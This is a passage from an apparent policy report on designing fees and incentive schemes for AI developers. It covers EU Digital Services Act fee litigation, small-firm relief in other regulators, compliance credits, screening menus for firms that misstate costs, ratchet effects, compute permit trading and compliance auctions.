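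In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court did not object to a common method for counting users. It reasoned that a fee of this kind depends more on how a service's user numbers compare with those of other services than on the absolute number. The same is true of compute. If a regulator overstated every developer's compute by 30%, nobody's share would change, but overstating only B's by 30% would raise B's fee from $3.2 million to $3.9 million. Regulators should therefore be more willing to accept a crude measure that they apply to everyone than careful figures that developers have each calculated in their own way.

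The companies still had to pay, because the judges found nothing wrong with the obligation itself and kept the annulled decisions in effect while the Commission fixed the procedure, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). De la Vega (2025) notes in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee* that the Commission could correct the procedure by amending its existing regulation instead of writing a new one.

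The Commission has been slow to adopt new rules. After the ruling, it told reporters that it had 12 months to do so, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*. But both judgments were under appeal by March 2026, so they were not final and the 12 months had not begun. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made the counting method a lower priority in February 2026. The Commission had still not adopted a delegated act on counting users by November 10, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). Google, Amazon and Zalando have also brought their own cases, and eleven cases were in progress by the end of March 2026.

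The way users are counted can change the total a great deal. Legal 500 describes a case about Stripchat, a video site whose provider reported about 31 million monthly EU users after removing visitors who looked at only one page. The Commission decided that the provider's data already left out most of those visitors and counted about 62 million. The provider later recalculated the figure as 37 million. The General Court sided with the Commission in October 2026. The case concerned whether the site was large enough for the strictest rules, but the same disagreement would double a fee based on user numbers.

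New York could avoid some of these disputes if, before sending the first bills, it adopted a regulation that states the basis for its shares and how to measure it. Companies would have less to dispute if that basis were a figure they already report in audited accounts, such as revenue, rather than compute or user numbers.

### Fee relief for small firms in other sectors

Regulators of medicines, nuclear materials and online services have had to decide how much to charge small firms and who should cover the resulting shortfall.

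In fiscal year 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can have the fee waived once, for its first application, if it has no approved drug on the market. The agency sets its fees by dividing a revenue target among the applications it expects companies to pay for, so each waiver raises the fee for the others.

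The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers small firms a lower annual fee as long as they stay small. Many of these firms hold licences to use radioactive material in medical or industrial equipment. Under the commission's 2023 fee schedule, a service business with average receipts between $555,000 and $8 million paid no more than $5,200 a year, and one with lower receipts paid $1,000. Taxpayers cover the discount, because Congress does not require the commission to recover that money from other licensees.

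In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom charges fees under the Online Safety Act only to providers with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from the services it regulates and at least £10 million in revenue connected with the UK. When it consulted on the scheme in 2024, Ofcom expected the fee to be around 0.02–0.03% of revenue. At that rate, A would pay $4 million to $6 million and D would pay $120,000 to $180,000. B would be exempt because its revenue is roughly £225 million.

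An exemption like Ofcom's costs the other payers very little. In the $12 million example with a revenue basis, exempting B would add about $170,000 to the combined bills of A and D. Such an exemption would also cause little bunching below the £250 million line, since a provider that crossed it would owe only £50,000 to £75,000.

C has no revenue, so it would owe nothing in Britain and $1,000 under the nuclear schedule. If it had fewer than 500 employees, it would also meet the conditions for the drug waiver. Low sales are a reasonable sign of limited means for a radiography business, but not for C. An AI law that borrows one of these tests should therefore refuse relief to any company that spends more than, say, $100 million a year on research. None of the four developers would then qualify. The regulator would also need a way to catch false claims to the small-firm rate.

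### Giving credit for compliance spending

All the fees so far ignore what a developer spends on compliance. A regulator could take account of it by deducting part of that spending from the fee:

fee = base share − s × verified compliance cost

Here s is the fraction of each dollar of verified cost that the regulator credits against the fee. If the base share is $3 million, the verified cost is $2 million and s is 0.5, the fee is $2 million. At that rate, a developer would save 50 cents for every dollar it overstated its costs, so the formula counts only verified costs.

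The credit also weakens the incentive to keep real costs down. The table shows what happens if a developer with a $3 million base share lets its compliance cost rise from $2 million to $3 million without improving safety.

| Credit rate (s) | Fee plus compliance at a $2 million cost | Fee plus compliance at a $3 million cost | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $6 million | $1 million |
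| 0.5 | $4 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 | $3 million | $3 million | None |

The developer's total outlay is its base share plus (1 − s) times its compliance cost. When s is 1, compliance costs don't change the total, so an honest developer has no reason to look for a cheaper auditor or cut a useless procedure. Once the credit has used up the whole fee, however, the developer pays for any further compliance spending itself unless the regulator offers refunds.

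Credits also reduce the regulator's revenue. Suppose four developers each owe a $3 million share, spend $2 million on compliance and receive half of that as credit. The regulator collects $8 million instead of $12 million. To recover the rest, it has to raise each base share to $4 million, so each developer again pays $3 million after the credit. Unless taxpayers cover the shortfall, credits can only move money from developers with low compliance costs to those with high ones.

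A credit for compliance costs can help the developer under the least strain. Compliance costs in the first section ranged from $10.4 million for D to $25 million for A. With equal base shares and a credit rate of 10%, the credits total $5.8 million, so each base share must rise to $4.45 million. A's fee falls to $1.95 million, while D's rises to $3.41 million. A gains because it spends the most in dollars, even though compliance takes the smallest share of its budget. If the aim is to relieve strain, the regulator should base the credit on compliance cost as a share of the R&D budget.

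A better version credits a standard amount for each task, regardless of what the developer actually spends. Suppose the regulator decides that an outside audit should cost $2 million and credits half of that, or $1 million, to any developer that completes one. A developer that gets the audit done for $1.5 million keeps the whole $500,000 it saves, and inflating the invoice would not increase its credit. The regulator only has to verify that the audit took place and met the required standard.

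But a standard amount ignores the differences in cost that the credit was supposed to address. A developer that has to build a testing team from nothing gets the same credit as one that already has a team. Standard credits therefore make more sense as a reward for safety work that the law doesn't require, such as sharing test methods with competitors. Such work benefits the public, but a developer might not otherwise pay for it.

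## Why developers would misstate their costs, and how a menu of choices prevents it

A regulator that wants to account for the cost differences that standard credits ignore has to find out which developers have high costs, and it can't rely on asking them. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, thought firms would probably exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution even if nobody had told them how the regulator would use their answers.

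The regulator can learn more from what developers choose. It can offer a menu of packages, each combining some obligations with a fee, and design it so that low-cost developers prefer one package and high-cost developers prefer another.

### Two developers that look alike

Suppose two developers have the same revenue and plan models of the same size. Permission to train is worth $40 million to each. The regulator can choose the level of safeguards it demands, q, where a higher level means more testing and tighter security. In millions of dollars, level q costs the low-cost developer q²/2 and the high-cost developer q², and it prevents harm to society worth 12q. The regulator knows all of these figures but can't tell which type a given developer is, only that the two types are equally likely.

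A developer's profit is $40 million minus its safeguard costs and its fee. The regulator counts that profit once and the fee twice, on the view that a dollar of public money is worth more than a dollar of profit:

welfare = 12q + profit + 2 × fee

A regulator that could see each developer's costs would raise the fee until no profit was left. Welfare would then be 80 + 12q minus twice the safeguard cost. For the low-cost developer, welfare is highest at q = 6, where it reaches 116 with $18 million of safeguards and a $22 million fee. For the high-cost developer, it is highest at q = 3, where it reaches 98 with $9 million of safeguards and a $31 million fee. Average welfare is 107.

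Suppose the regulator can't see the costs, so it announces these two packages and asks each developer for its type. The high-cost developer has no reason to lie. Level 6 would cost it $36 million, and with the $22 million fee it would lose $18 million. But the low-cost developer can provide level 3 for $4.5 million. If it answers honestly, it keeps nothing, but if it claims high costs and pays the $31 million fee, it keeps $4.5 million. Both developers therefore claim high costs and provide level 3, and average welfare falls to 100.25.

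### Building the menu

A workable menu must satisfy two kinds of constraint. The participation constraints require that neither developer makes a loss, since it would otherwise not train at all. The incentive constraints require that neither developer does better by choosing the package meant for the other. The low-cost developer's package has safeguard level q₁ and fee f₁, and the high-cost developer's package has safeguard level q₂ and fee f₂.

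| Constraint | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 40 − q₁²/2 − f₁ ≥ 0 | 40 − q₂² − f₂ ≥ 0 |
| Incentive | 40 − q₁²/2 − f₁ ≥ 40 − q₂²/2 − f₂ | 40 − q₂² − f₂ ≥ 40 − q₁² − f₁ |

A menu that meets both incentive constraints is incentive compatible. In this example, the regulator has to work with only two of the four conditions, because the other two then hold automatically.

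The high-cost developer's participation constraint limits its fee to f₂ = 40 − q₂², and the regulator charges the full amount. A low-cost developer that took the same package would spend half as much on safeguards and keep the difference, q₂²/2. To satisfy its incentive constraint, the regulator must leave it at least that much profit in its own package. This profit is called the information rent, because the developer earns it only when the regulator can't see its costs. The highest fee that leaves the low-cost developer this profit is f₁ = 40 − q₁²/2 − q₂²/2.

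The regulator could keep levels 6 and 3 and cut the low-cost developer's fee from $22 million to $17.5 million. That would make honesty worthwhile, and average welfare would be 104.75. But the regulator can do slightly better by lowering q₂, because the rent depends on q₂ alone. A small cut from level 3 does very little harm, since welfare is nearly flat around its best point, while the rent starts falling immediately. Average welfare is:

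80 + ½(12q₁ − q₁² − q₂²/2) + ½(12q₂ − 2q₂²)

The best q₁ is still 6. The regulator should lower q₂ until the welfare lost on the high-cost developer's safeguards, 12 − 4q₂ per unit, equals the rent saved, q₂ per unit. That gives q₂ = 2.4. The fee is then $34.24 million for the light package and $19.12 million for the strict package, and the information rent is $2.88 million.

| Profit, $ million | Strict package (level 6, fee 19.12) | Light package (level 2.4, fee 34.24) |
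|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| High-cost developer | −15.12 | 0 |

The low-cost developer is exactly indifferent, so in practice the regulator would cut the strict package's fee a little further to tip the choice.

The best light package depends on how common each type is. If 90% of developers had low costs, the regulator would be paying the rent to nearly everyone, so it would cut q₂ to about 0.9. If only 10% did, q₂ would be about 2.9. A regulator that knows little about the industry could therefore choose badly. *Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) identifies conditions under which the same list of options stays best whatever the mix of types, and only the prices have to change. Under those conditions, a legislature could write the packages into law and let the regulator adjust the fees as it learned more.

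Sometimes the best menu has no light package. Suppose training causes another $96 million of expected harm whatever the safeguards. A regulator that knew the costs would still let the high-cost developer train, because the welfare of $98 million exceeds the harm. With the menu, that developer contributes only $97.28 million, which is $1.28 million more than the harm, and offering it the light package means leaving $2.88 million with the low-cost developer. The regulator does better to offer only level 6 for $22 million, which keeps the high-cost developer out. Laffont and Martimort, in a draft of their textbook *The Theory of Incentives*, call this outcome shut-down.

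### How much the menu gains

The comparison below uses the original example, without the extra $96 million of harm. Under the uniform rule, which economists call pooling, the regulator chooses the best single package that both developers will accept.

| Policy | Low-cost developer: level, fee | High-cost developer: level, fee | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the costs | 6, $22 million | 3, $31 million | 107 |
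| Best menu | 6, $19.12 million | 2.4, $34.24 million | 105.2 |
| One uniform rule | 3.43, $28.24 million | 3.43, $28.24 million | 100.6 |
| Regulator believes every claim | 3, $31 million | 3, $31 million | 100.25 |

Under a uniform rule, welfare is 6.4 lower because the regulator can't see developers' compliance costs, and the menu recovers 4.6 of that loss. Asking developers for their costs and believing every answer is worse than not asking, because the regulator ends up with a uniform rule designed for the wrong average cost.

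The low-cost developer has reason to oppose the menu, because its profit falls from $5.9 million under the uniform rule to $2.88 million under the menu. The high-cost developer makes no profit in any row, so the menu gives it lighter duties but no financial relief. A legislature that wants to help struggling developers also needs to lower the fees.

### Why lighter duties need a higher fee

In the best menu, the light package costs $15.12 million more in fees than the strict one. The low-cost developer would save exactly $15.12 million on safeguards by taking the light package, so the extra fee cancels what it would gain by pretending to have high costs. The high-cost developer saves $30.24 million, so it still gains after paying the extra fee. Any fee gap between those two amounts would lead each developer to choose the package meant for it, provided the fees didn't drive either of them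 out. With a smaller gap, both would want the light package.

If the light package also had the lower fee, every developer would choose it, whatever its compliance costs. Lawmakers could easily make this mistake, because it seems natural to give a developer that struggles with compliance both fewer duties and a discount. New York's law gives its lighter tier fewer duties and no fee, but it assigns tiers by revenue, which the state can check. A tier that developers could enter by declaring high compliance costs would need to combine fewer duties with a higher fee. Kaplow's charges for harm already do this, since exempt developers pay three times as much per operation as regulated ones.

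Ordinary supervisory fees are too small to sort developers this way. If supervision costs $1 million per developer and the regulator may only recover its costs, it can collect $2 million from the two developers, so the fee gap can be at most $2 million. With the strict package at level 6, the light package could be set no lower than about 5.7, or the low-cost developer would switch to it. To set it lower while still only recovering its costs, the regulator would have to be able to pay developers as well as charge them. It could charge $8.56 million for the light package at level 2.4 and pay $6.56 million to a developer that takes the strict one. The gap would still be $15.12 million, and the regulator would collect $2 million in total.

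Without payments in either direction, a menu can't work, because both developers would choose whichever package had fewer duties. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which the best policy for a regulator in that position is to cap the monopolist's price. The counterpart for AI developers would be a single minimum standard. A legislature that won't allow fees large enough to sort developers by cost should probably stop trying to adjust duties to claimed costs.

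### When a small developer can't pay

A fee of $34.24 million is 0.2% of A's R&D budget and 8.6% of D's. The permission may be worth $40 million to a small developer over several years, but the fee is due before the model earns anything.

Suppose the high-cost developer can spend only $20 million in advance, including the cost of its safeguards. At level 2.4, the regulator can charge it at most $14.24 million. To keep the gap between the two fees at $15.12 million, the regulator has to pay the low-cost developer $0.88 million instead of charging it $19.12 million. Each developer still chooses the option meant for it, with the same safeguards as before, but the regulator collects $20 million less from each.

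The regulator can limit this loss by offering small companies a separate menu. A's accounts show $20 billion in revenue, so it can't pass for D and claim the lower fees. The menu for small companies then only has to separate those with high costs from those with low costs. The regulator could also let a developer pay its fee from later sales, although the regulator would lose the money if the developer failed.

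If the higher fee were waived for any small developer that reports high costs, every small developer would report high costs, even those with low costs. If policymakers want to help small developers, they should lower both fees by the same amount, which keeps the gap between them.

### What a dollar of fees is worth

Counting each dollar of fee revenue as two dollars is hard to defend for a rich country. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) cites a suggestion that raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy about $1.30 in developed countries. If fees replace taxes, a dollar of fees is therefore worth about $1.30. The table shows how the best menu changes. A minus sign means the regulator pays the developer.

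| Value of a fee dollar | Strict level | Strict fee, $ million | Light level with known costs | Light level in the menu | Light fee, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6 | 19.12 | 3 | 2.4 | 34.24 |
| $1.30 | 9.2 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| $1.00 | 12 | −50 or less | 6 | 6 | 4 |

As the regulator places less value on fees, it asks for more safeguards and is less concerned about the information rent. When it values a dollar of fees at $1.30, it lowers the high-cost developer's safeguards by 10% to reduce the rent, compared with 20% at $2.00. At $1.00, it doesn't lower them at all, because a dollar of rent is then only a transfer from the public to the developer, and the regulator values a dollar equally whichever of them has it.

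In that last case, the regulator doesn't need to know how common each type is. It can set a high starting fee and cut it by $12 million, the unit's value to society, for each unit of safeguards. The low-cost developer then chooses level 12 and the high-cost developer chooses level 6. This is the same as Kaplow's harm charge, and it depends just as much on a reliable figure for harm.

It also requires the regulator to pay the low-cost developer at least $50 million, which few legislatures would accept. If the regulator can't pay developers, the best menu at $1.00 offers about level 7.6 for free and level 4.7 for $18.2 million. The high-cost developer's safeguards are again below the ideal level of 6, this time because the regulator can't reward the low-cost developer enough. So the case for weakening the light package depends on the value of public money and on whether the regulator may pay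 developers. The light package costs more in all of these menus, though.

### Where the theory comes from

The two kinds of constraint come from work on monopolies such as electricity companies. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator that sets a firm's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. It looks for the policy that most benefits society while leaving the firm with no loss and no reason to misreport. In the simplest version, which Armstrong and Sappington set out, a low-cost firm charges what it costs to produce one more unit. A high-cost firm must charge more than its own cost of producing one more unit, so it sells less, and a low-cost firm gains less by imitating it. In the AI example, the cut from level 3 to 2.4 likewise reduces what a low-cost developer gains by claiming high costs.

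Pollution economists studied this problem in cases where many firms report at once. As Dasgupta and colleagues describe it, Kwerel's 1977 scheme has the regulator issue tradable pollution licences and pay firms a subsidy for any they hold but don't use. The regulator sets the number of licences and the subsidy based on the costs that firms report. If firms exaggerate their costs, they get more licences, but the higher subsidy raises the minimum price of a licence. If they understate their costs, licences become scarce and expensive. A firm therefore does best by reporting its true costs, as long as it expects the others to do the same.

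Kwerel's scheme works only if there are too many firms for any one to influence the licence price, which rules out an industry with four frontier developers. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a tax that works with few firms. Each firm pays the total damage from pollution plus the other firms' reported clean-up costs, with an adjustment that its own report can't affect. Apart from that adjustment, a firm's own costs and its tax add up to the cost to society, so it gains nothing by lying, whatever the others report. But the regulator still has to know how much damage each level of pollution causes, and the taxes needn't add up to any particular budget.

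Economists have only begun to apply this theory to AI. Tsoy, for instance, assumes that all firms using a provider's model are alike, so there are no cost types to separate. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* allows for hidden differences between providers, but warns that a mechanism that works for each test separately may fail when a provider has to pass several.

### When today's choice sets tomorrow's rule

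A menu works less well if the regulator later uses what it learns from developers' choices. Suppose both developers need permission again the following year. By then, the regulator knows which one has low costs, so it can offer that developer level 6 for $22 million and take all its profit. If the low-cost developer had instead chosen the light package in the first year, the regulator would think it had high costs. In the second year it would get level 3 for $31 million and keep $4.5 million. Since the two packages were equally profitable for it in the first year, the prospect of that $4.5 million is enough to make it choose the light package and hide its low costs.

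This is the ratchet effect, which economists first studied in centrally planned economies. A manager has little reason to produce a good result one year if it leads the planners to demand more the next.

The regulator can still get an honest choice by cutting the first-year fee for the strict package by another $4.5 million, to $14.62 million. Welfare then averages 209.95 over the two years. The figure would be higher, at 210.4, if the regulator could instead commit to offering the same menu in both years, regardless of what it learned in the first.

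Getting developers to report their costs honestly is harder when one choice affects many years. If a developer's choice sets its rules for the next four years, the regulator has to cut the first-year fee by $18 million, to $1.12 million. At that fee, a high-cost developer would take the strict package for a year, make $2.88 million and then drop out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey written for the economist's Nobel Prize, calls this strategy "take the money and run". It would be especially easy for a developer that trains one large model and then pauses for several years.

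Laffont and Tirole (1988) proved a stronger result for firms whose costs can lie anywhere in a range. If the regulator can't commit to future rules at all, no first-period menu will make every firm reveal its costs, so some pooling always remains. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) shows that some pooling can be best even for a regulator-like principal that does commit, when only the other party knows whether and when it has discovered something.

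One remedy is for the law to bar the regulator from using a developer's choice of package to tighten that developer's duties, while leaving it free to raise standards for everyone when evidence of danger grows. This would be more practical than reviewing the rules less often, because AI changes too quickly for a regulator to leave safety duties alone for five years. A later legislature could still remove this protection, and developers would take that risk into account.

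The ratchet effect can also arise without a menu. Under O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger, a duty takes effect once a cheap enough compliance tool exists. A developer that builds such a tool for its own use would have a reason to keep it secret, because announcing it could make the duty take effect sooner.

### Keeping the incentive to cut costs

The example held developers' costs fixed, but a real developer can lower them by automating tests or finding a cheaper auditor. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, analysed a regulator that can see what a firm spends but not how hard it tried to spend less. The regulator's best menu combines a fixed payment with a share of any cost overrun. The most efficient firm gets only the fixed payment, so it keeps every dollar it saves. Less efficient firms get part of their costs back, which gives them less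 reason to economise.

The credit for verified compliance costs can work the same way. Suppose the same required work costs one developer $10 million and another $20 million. The regulator lets each choose between a $5 million fee with no credit and a $12.5 million fee with a credit for half the developer's verified costs.

| Total outlay, $ million | $5 million fee, no credit | $12.5 million fee, half credit |
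|---|---|---|
| Developer with $10 million costs | 15 | 17.5 |
| Developer with $20 million costs | 25 | 22.5 |

Any developer that expects to spend less than $15 million will turn down the credit. The high-cost developer pays a net fee of $2.5 million, less than the low-cost developer's $5 million. The high-cost developer can pay less here because both have the same duties and a developer must spend the money to get the credit. This works only if the regulator can verify the spending, for example by auditing developers that report high costs, as *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) recommends.

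However, the high-cost developer keeps only 50 cents of each dollar it saves, which weakens its incentive to cut costs. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator accepts some of the resulting waste because eliminating it would leave efficient firms with larger rents. High compliance spending therefore does not prove that a rule is badly designed.

A real regulator will face more than two cost levels, but it may not need many more options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2003 result that a choice between full reimbursement and a fixed price achieves at least three-quarters of the benefit of the ideal menu. The result assumes that costs are evenly spread and that further effort becomes steadily harder. According to the Academy, some American regulators have offered firms a similar choice.

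Information rent also has a benefit, which is that it rewards developers for becoming cheaper to regulate. Under the menu with levels 6 and 2.4, suppose a developer can invest in testing tools beforehand and raise its chance of having low costs from 50% to 75%. If the regulator could see costs, it would take the whole benefit, so the developer would never invest. Under the menu, the developer expects to gain a quarter of the $2.88 million rent, or $0.72 million. But the investment raises welfare by almost $4 million before its cost is subtracted, so the developer would still turn down a worthwhile investment of $2 million.

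The regulator can encourage more investment by leaving developers a larger rent. If it returned the light package to level 3 and cut the strict package's fee to $17.5 million, the rent would rise to $4.5 million, and an investment of up to about $1.1 million would pay for itself. Average welfare, net of that investment, would be 107, compared with 105.2 under the original menu with no investment.

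Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, studies this problem for a client that hires a researcher and can't see what the researcher has invested. With two cost types, the researcher may invest too little but never too much, though overinvestment is possible with three. Wang also finds that the need to reward investment can eliminate the usual cut in what the client asks of the high-cost type, as it does here. A regulator that expects compliance tools to improve quickly should therefore worry less about letting low-cost developers keep some profit.

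### Looking weak to regulators and strong to investors

A developer reporting what its model can do may have reasons both to overstate and to understate it. A strong result can bring stricter duties, but it also attracts investors and customers. Economists call these countervailing incentives. Armstrong and Sappington describe a firm whose fixed costs are high when its running costs are low. If it overstates its running costs, it has to understate its fixed costs, and within a certain range it gains nothing from lying either way. The regulator then gets the same outcome as if it knew the firm's costs, without paying any rent.

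The same can happen with the packages that failed earlier, level 6 for $22 million and level 3 for $31 million. Suppose the low-cost developer also has the more capable model, and the regulator publishes each developer's choice. Investors take the strict package as a sign of a capable model, and their confidence is worth an amount I to the developer. The low-cost developer would gain $4.5 million but lose I by posing as high-cost. If the high-cost developer posed as low-cost, it would gain I but lose $18 million. Both developers therefore choose honestly if I is between $4.5 million and $18 million.

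Below that range, the capable developer hides its strength, and above it, the weaker developer exaggerates its own and takes on safeguards that are expensive for it. At the frontier, investors' confidence could easily be worth more than $18 million, so exaggeration may be the more common problem. It is also less dangerous than hiding strength, because the regulator wastes effort on a weak model instead of missing a strong one.

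But investors keep a developer honest only if they and the regulator see the same claims. A developer that publishes its test results has to satisfy both with one document. If it reports to the regulator confidentially, it can call a model modest in that report and a breakthrough in a pitch to investors. A regulator should therefore ask for the capability claims that a developer makes to investors and compare them with the developer's regulatory filings.

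Investors may also care about capabilities other than the dangerous ones. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. It argues that companies that do disclose risks gain little credit and may attract criticism. A developer might therefore advertise how well its model writes software but say little about how well it could attack other people's software.

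Developers have no such opposing incentive to report higher training compute. A low figure can keep a model below a legal threshold and also suggest to investors that the developer trains efficiently, so the regulator has to check compute for itself.

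## Permits, auctions and test-based licences

A menu works only if the regulator can charge very different fees and has some idea how many developers have high costs. In other designs, developers sort themselves by trading with each other, by competing for a reward, or by staking money on how their own models will perform in tests.

### Trading the right to use compute

In a tradable permit system, the regulator caps total training compute, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets developers buy and sell them. Suppose B and C each plan another model of 2×10^26 FLOP. Each permit covers 10^25 FLOP, so the two developers want 40 permits, but the regulator issues only 32. A developer's marginal cost rises as it gives up more compute. After x units of 10^25 FLOP, the marginal cost is $3 million × x for B and $1 million × x for C.

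If each developer gets 16 permits and can't trade, both give up four units. The last unit costs B $12 million and C only $4 million, so both gain if C sells B a permit at any price between those amounts. They keep trading until their marginal costs are equal, at $6 million. B has then given up two units and C six, and the total cost has fallen from $32 million to $24 million without the regulator needing to know either developer's costs.

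The regulator can also favour B, whose research budget is less than a third of C's, by giving it more of the free permits.

| Free permits | Compute used after trading | B's net cost | C's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 each | B 18, C 14 | $18 million | $6 million |
| B 20, C 12 | B 18, C 14 | −$6 million | $30 million |

The second allocation moves $24 million from C to B, but each developer uses the same compute as before. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) calls this the independence property and credits the proof to Montgomery (1972). This property makes permits attractive to politicians, who can hand out favours without weakening the rule. In 1990 the US Senate gave bonus pollution permits to Ohio power companies that relied on high-sulphur coal, which won the support of Ohio's Senator John Glenn.

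Permits work less well for AI safety than for pollution. A given amount of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from one power station or 32. But if each permit covered 10^25 FLOP, 32 permits could cover 32 models of that size or a single model of 3.2×10^26 FLOP, which would probably be more dangerous than any of the smaller ones. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, trading can increase it by letting the richest developer buy everyone's permits. A cap on total compute also loosens as training becomes more efficient.

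### When there are few traders

The independence property depends on a competitive market, but a market for frontier training permits would have only a few large traders. Hahn and Stavins explain that a dominant seller holds back permits to raise the price, while a dominant buyer buys too few to keep the price low.

Suppose each developer starts with 16 permits and C can set the price. C does best by selling only 1.1 permits at $8.6 million each, instead of two at $6 million. Trade still saves $6.5 million of the possible $8 million. If B instead starts with 20 permits and sets the price, it sells 1.6 at $6.4 million each. B therefore uses 17.1 units under the first allocation and 18.4 under the second, so the allocation of free permits now affects how much each developer trains.

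A large company might also buy permits just to raise its rivals' costs. Ten permits at $6 million each would cost company A $60 million, or 0.4% of its R&D budget.

Small firms may also be unable to raise the cash for a permit, even when it would pay for itself. Free permits can then stop a firm from leaving the market, so free allocation also changes who uses the compute in the cases where it helps a small developer most.

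European power companies provide some evidence on how much this matters. In 2013, power companies in most EU countries lost a large share of their free carbon permits, but a special rule let those in eight countries keep many of theirs, as the Berlin School of Economics explains. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* compared the two groups and found that emissions did not depend on free permits, either overall or among larger emitters. Companies that lost free permits bought more permits. The evidence on small emitters, which are the most likely to be short of cash, was only suggestive.

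### Combining permits with fees

If the number of permits is fixed, their price is uncertain, because the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost developers to use less compute. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed combining permits with upper and lower limits on their price. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) summarises the result as showing that a well-chosen combination works better than permits or a tax alone.

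Suppose the regulator sells extra permits to anyone who offers $9 million and buys back any permit for $3 million.

| Cost of giving up compute | Price with 32 permits | Price with limits | Compute used with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of what the regulator expected | $2 million | $3 million | 28 units |
| As expected | $6 million | $6 million | 32 units |
| Three times what it expected | $18 million | $9 million | 36 units |

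Developers give up more compute if doing so turns out to be cheap. If it turns out to be expensive, they pay $9 million per unit to exceed the cap and avoid much larger losses. This fee also limits how far a dominant seller can raise the price.

Christiansen and Smith study industries with too few firms for a permit market to work, which is a better description of frontier AI. They find that an emissions tax combined with either a required clean technology or a subsidy for investing in one can be more efficient than the tax alone. For AI, the equivalent would be Kaplow's harm charge combined with either mandatory safeguards or subsidies for them.

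### The 2026 proposal for AI cap-and-trade

In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi proposed a permit system for the power that large companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They designed it to reduce emissions and to help academics and smaller companies compete. They chose inference partly because they feared that a cap on all computation would harm research. The system would not limit training, including that of the four invented developers.

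Each company would get free allowances according to a formula:

allowances = computation × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power the regulator allows per operation. If two companies do the same amount of computation and each receive 100 allowances, the one that needs only 80 can sell 20 to the one that needs 120. An efficient start-up could earn money this way. The regulator can also adjust each company's assistance factor, for example to penalise monopolistic behaviour, and could use it to favour small developers.

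Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computation under the system, because every operation uses up an allowance they could have sold. If doubling a model's computation halves its error, and an allowance costs as much as running the operation it covers, computation falls by 29%.

However, the proof assumes that a company's allowances are fixed, while the formula gives more allowances to a company that computes more. A company whose efficiency matched the benchmark would eventually receive a new allowance for every extra one it used, so it would have little reason to compute less, though it would still gain by using less power per operation. Stavins, writing in HuffPost, lists allocations that rise with output among the features that can break the independence property. The total number of allowances would also grow with the industry unless the regulator kept tightening the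 benchmark, so the cap might not be very restrictive.

### An auction for compliance

A minimum safety standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) try to create that incentive by making developers compete.

The regulator announces a minimum compliance level and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and this spending is its bid. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the others at random. Both models in a pair can go on sale, but only the more compliant one earns the reward. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent.

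Suppose the minimum costs $10 million to reach, and the reward is worth between nothing and $10 million to different developers, with values spread evenly. If v is the reward's value to a developer in millions of dollars, its best bid is:

bid = 10 + v²/20

A developer that values the reward at $2 million spends $10.2 million, and one that values it at $10 million spends $15 million. The average is about $11.7 million. The reward can also draw in developers that would otherwise stay out. If a model would earn $9 million on the market, its developer won't spend $10 million to meet a plain standard. But if the developer values the reward at $8 million, it will spend $13.2 million, have an 80% chance of winning the reward, and make an expected profit of $2.2 million.

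Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these figures from assumed distributions of how much developers value release and the reward, and no real developers took part. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum standard is so cheap to meet that every developer enters or so expensive that none does.

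The calculations also assume that a given amount of spending buys the same compliance at every developer. The only real-world support is an experiment with image classifiers, in which raising the share of minority faces in the training data from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4. This suggests that more spending helps, but it doesn't show whether D would need to spend twice as much as A to make a model equally secure. The auction sorts developers by how much they value the reward and doesn't account for the differences in compliance cost that a regulator might want to correct for.

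The choice of reward could make those differences worse. If the winner can release its model a month earlier, the reward is worth about $167 million to A and $5 million to D, based on the earlier estimates of the cost of delay, so A would outspend D almost every time. A cash credit would be fairer, but the regulator would have to fund it.

Random pairing makes the reward depend partly on luck, since the second-best model earns nothing if it is paired with the best. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or paying each developer a share of the reward based on its rank. The median developer would then get half the reward.

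### Licences that depend on test results

With a test-based licence, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and earns more if its model does well on tests. The licences in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* set these earnings so that only developers with compliant models expect to earn more than the fee.

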